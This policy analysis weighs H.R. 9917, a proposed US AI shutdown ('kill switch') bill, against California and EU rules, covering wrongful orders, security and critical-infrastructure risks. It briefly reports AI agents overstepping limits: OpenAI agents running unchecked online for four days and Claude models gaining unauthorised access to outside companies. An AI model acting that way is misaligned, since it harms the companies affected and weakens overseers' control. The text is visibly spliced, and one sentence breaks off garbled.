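The complaint is largely right about this bill. The drafters specify which officials would decide, but leave the company to find the people who would act. They do partly address implementation by requiring the technical means in advance and government checks afterwards. Neither requirement existed when Commerce wrote to Anthropic.

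The bill would work poorly in the paper's own example, which is a harder case. It wouldn't cover the medium-sized company, whose revenue would be below the threshold, or the colocation operator, which rents out space but doesn't sell the model. It would cover the developer, which has no control over the machines. The Secretary could therefore send an order only to the one party that couldn't carry it out, unless the rules required developers to keep a remote switch in every model they license.

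*Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Klaassen and Frazier, 2026) argues that it remains dangerously unclear who would trigger a shutdown, what it would shut off and when it would be justified. H.R. 9917 is clear about who. An order under the bill could shut off anything from one account to an entire model, which is sensible because incidents vary. The bill is weakest on when a shutdown is justified, since its four kinds of incident range from a mass killing to a concealed action that harmed nobody.

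Two other House bills, described in *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), would mainly give the government more information. The FRONTIER Act would require risk management frameworks and assessments from large developers. The AI Incident Reporting Act would give developers seven days to report dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents to the Commerce Department, which would have 48 hours to tell Congress about the most serious. The seven-day deadline is shorter than the 15 days allowed by the Kill Switch Act, but longer than the four days for which, by the article's account, OpenAI's models operated unchecked on the internet.

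### California and the European Union

Two years earlier, in 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill with a shutdown requirement, SB 1047. It would have required developers of models costing more than $100 million to train to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly, and to write down the conditions for using it. Operators of large computing clusters would have had to be able to shut down the resources a customer was using. The bill would therefore have covered both the developer and the data centre operator in the table above.

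The law Newsom signed instead, SB 53, has no such requirement. Under it, the largest developers must publish how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents, and report those incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. A developer can meet these duties with a general description of its response, and the published frameworks contain little more.

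On 18 September 2026, Newsom issued an executive order that revived parts of the vetoed bill (Kuang, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, 2026). The order directs California's Government Operations Agency to speed up enforcement of recent AI laws (MyNewsLA, *Newsom Expands AI Oversight, Advances 'Kill Switch'*, 2026). It does not yet require a kill switch, but it asks experts to consider one, along with independent audits (CBS News, *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*, 2026). Newsom announced the experts five days later (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order*, 2026). They could recommend the staffing and drill requirements that the federal bill lacks, and California could apply them to most of the leading American labs, which are headquartered there.

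Under the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission can already require the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it, much as regulators can with other products. The Commission has to work through the provider, and the Act does not specify how many hours the provider has to take the model out of service.

Companies that sign the safety chapter of a voluntary code of practice agree to take appropriate measures if a model's risks become unacceptable, which can include withdrawing it. They also agree to report serious incidents, within two days if critical infrastructure has been disrupted and within five for a serious cybersecurity breach. They promise to give the people responsible for managing severe risks enough colleagues, money, information and computing power, but the code doesn't specify amounts. A company could therefore comply with a large risk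 department and only one engineer on call.

### The case for the bill

Supporters argue that the incidents of 2026 were warnings and that the next one could be worse. The article on Lieu's website says the problem extended beyond OpenAI. Anthropic reviewed its own hacking tests after the Hugging Face breach and found three incidents since April in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside companies. More than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Meta and other companies had signed a statement asking the federal government to help build tools to "deliberately pace" AI development.

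These incidents are a stronger argument for monitoring and for being able to find every copy than for giving the government power to order a shutdown. OpenAI stopped its agents' runs without an order once its staff understood what was happening, and an official in Washington would have learned of the problem later. An order would be most useful when a developer knows about a danger and refuses to act, which did not happen in any of the known breaches.

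The June dispute is a better argument for the bill, because it showed that the government will order a shutdown without a specific law. A statute with written triggers, a report to Congress and a deadline for reconsideration would constrain the government more than an export letter does, provided that officials used the statute.

### Wrongful and political orders

Officials can misjudge the evidence and wrongly order a shutdown. On 12 June Anthropic and the government disagreed about how much the jailbreak mattered, and Fable 5 was unavailable for more than two weeks while specialists examined the issue. Under H.R. 9917, a company that appealed at once could wait five days for an answer from the same Secretary who had issued the order. An independent technical panel that reviewed the order after the model was offline could shorten a mistaken shutdown without delaying a justified one.

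Officials might also use the power to punish a company they dislike. The Next Web's *A rogue AI hacked Hugging Face. Now Congress wants a kill switch* says the catch is that the Trump administration would decide when to use the kill switch. Rozenshtein gives reasons to take this risk seriously. The government reportedly had no plans in June to apply similar controls to other models with comparable hacking ability, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order against a company that was already suing the Pentagon. This evidence doesn't prove that the June order was political, but it is consistent with an administration acting on a grudge.

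The bill offers modest protection against abuse of the shutdown power. The president can fire all three cabinet-level officials involved, and the court reviews the shutdown only after it happens. The report to Congress may deter some abuse, since the Secretary would have to explain which incident had occurred. A requirement to treat similar models alike would help more, because a company could then object in court if its competitors' similar models were still running.

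### Security and the services that depend on a model

CyberScoop's article compares the kill switch to the Clipper Chip, an encryption device that the National Security Agency developed in 1993 with built-in access for the government. It argues that a switch is a deliberate weakness that attackers will eventually find a way to use. The Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), by a group of lawyers and technologists, makes a similar case and favors rigorous testing and secure design over a switch.

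The comparison is weak for models that a company runs on machines it controls. Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 before anybody proposed a law, and the bill would leave the controls with the company. The comparison is stronger for copies in customers' own buildings or on closed networks, where complying might mean adding a remote switch that does not exist now. A criminal who learned to use that switch could stop the model everywhere at once.

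A kill switch could also pass every inspection and still fail when a capable model or an insider tries to defeat it. The Clipper Chip had a similar weakness. In 1994 the cryptographer Matt Blaze reported a flaw that let users keep the chip's encryption while blocking the government's access to it.

Foreign governments may not want to run American agents that Washington can have switched off, according to a CyberScoop article. The June order had already angered Europeans and hurt people who were using the models to defend against cyberattacks, according to CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic relations. Some foreign customers may move to downloadable models, which an order to an American developer cannot shut down.

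The most practical objection to a shutdown order is that it would harm services that depend on the model. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn in *Load-Bearing* that AI is becoming integral to American critical infrastructure faster than operators are learning to protect themselves against the risks. Shutting down a model in five minutes would disrupt a water system or hospital that it helps run, and the danger will grow as operators forget how to work without it.

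H.R. 9917 requires the Secretary to consider the risk to critical infrastructure when writing the rules, and lets the Secretary require companies to be able to move dependent services to a backup or an earlier version. But nobody has to rehearse the move, and a hospital that relies on the model has no duty to keep a backup. Once an order arrives, the company must notify its users "to the extent practicable", so in a fast shutdown the hospital might get the notice at about the time the model stops responding.
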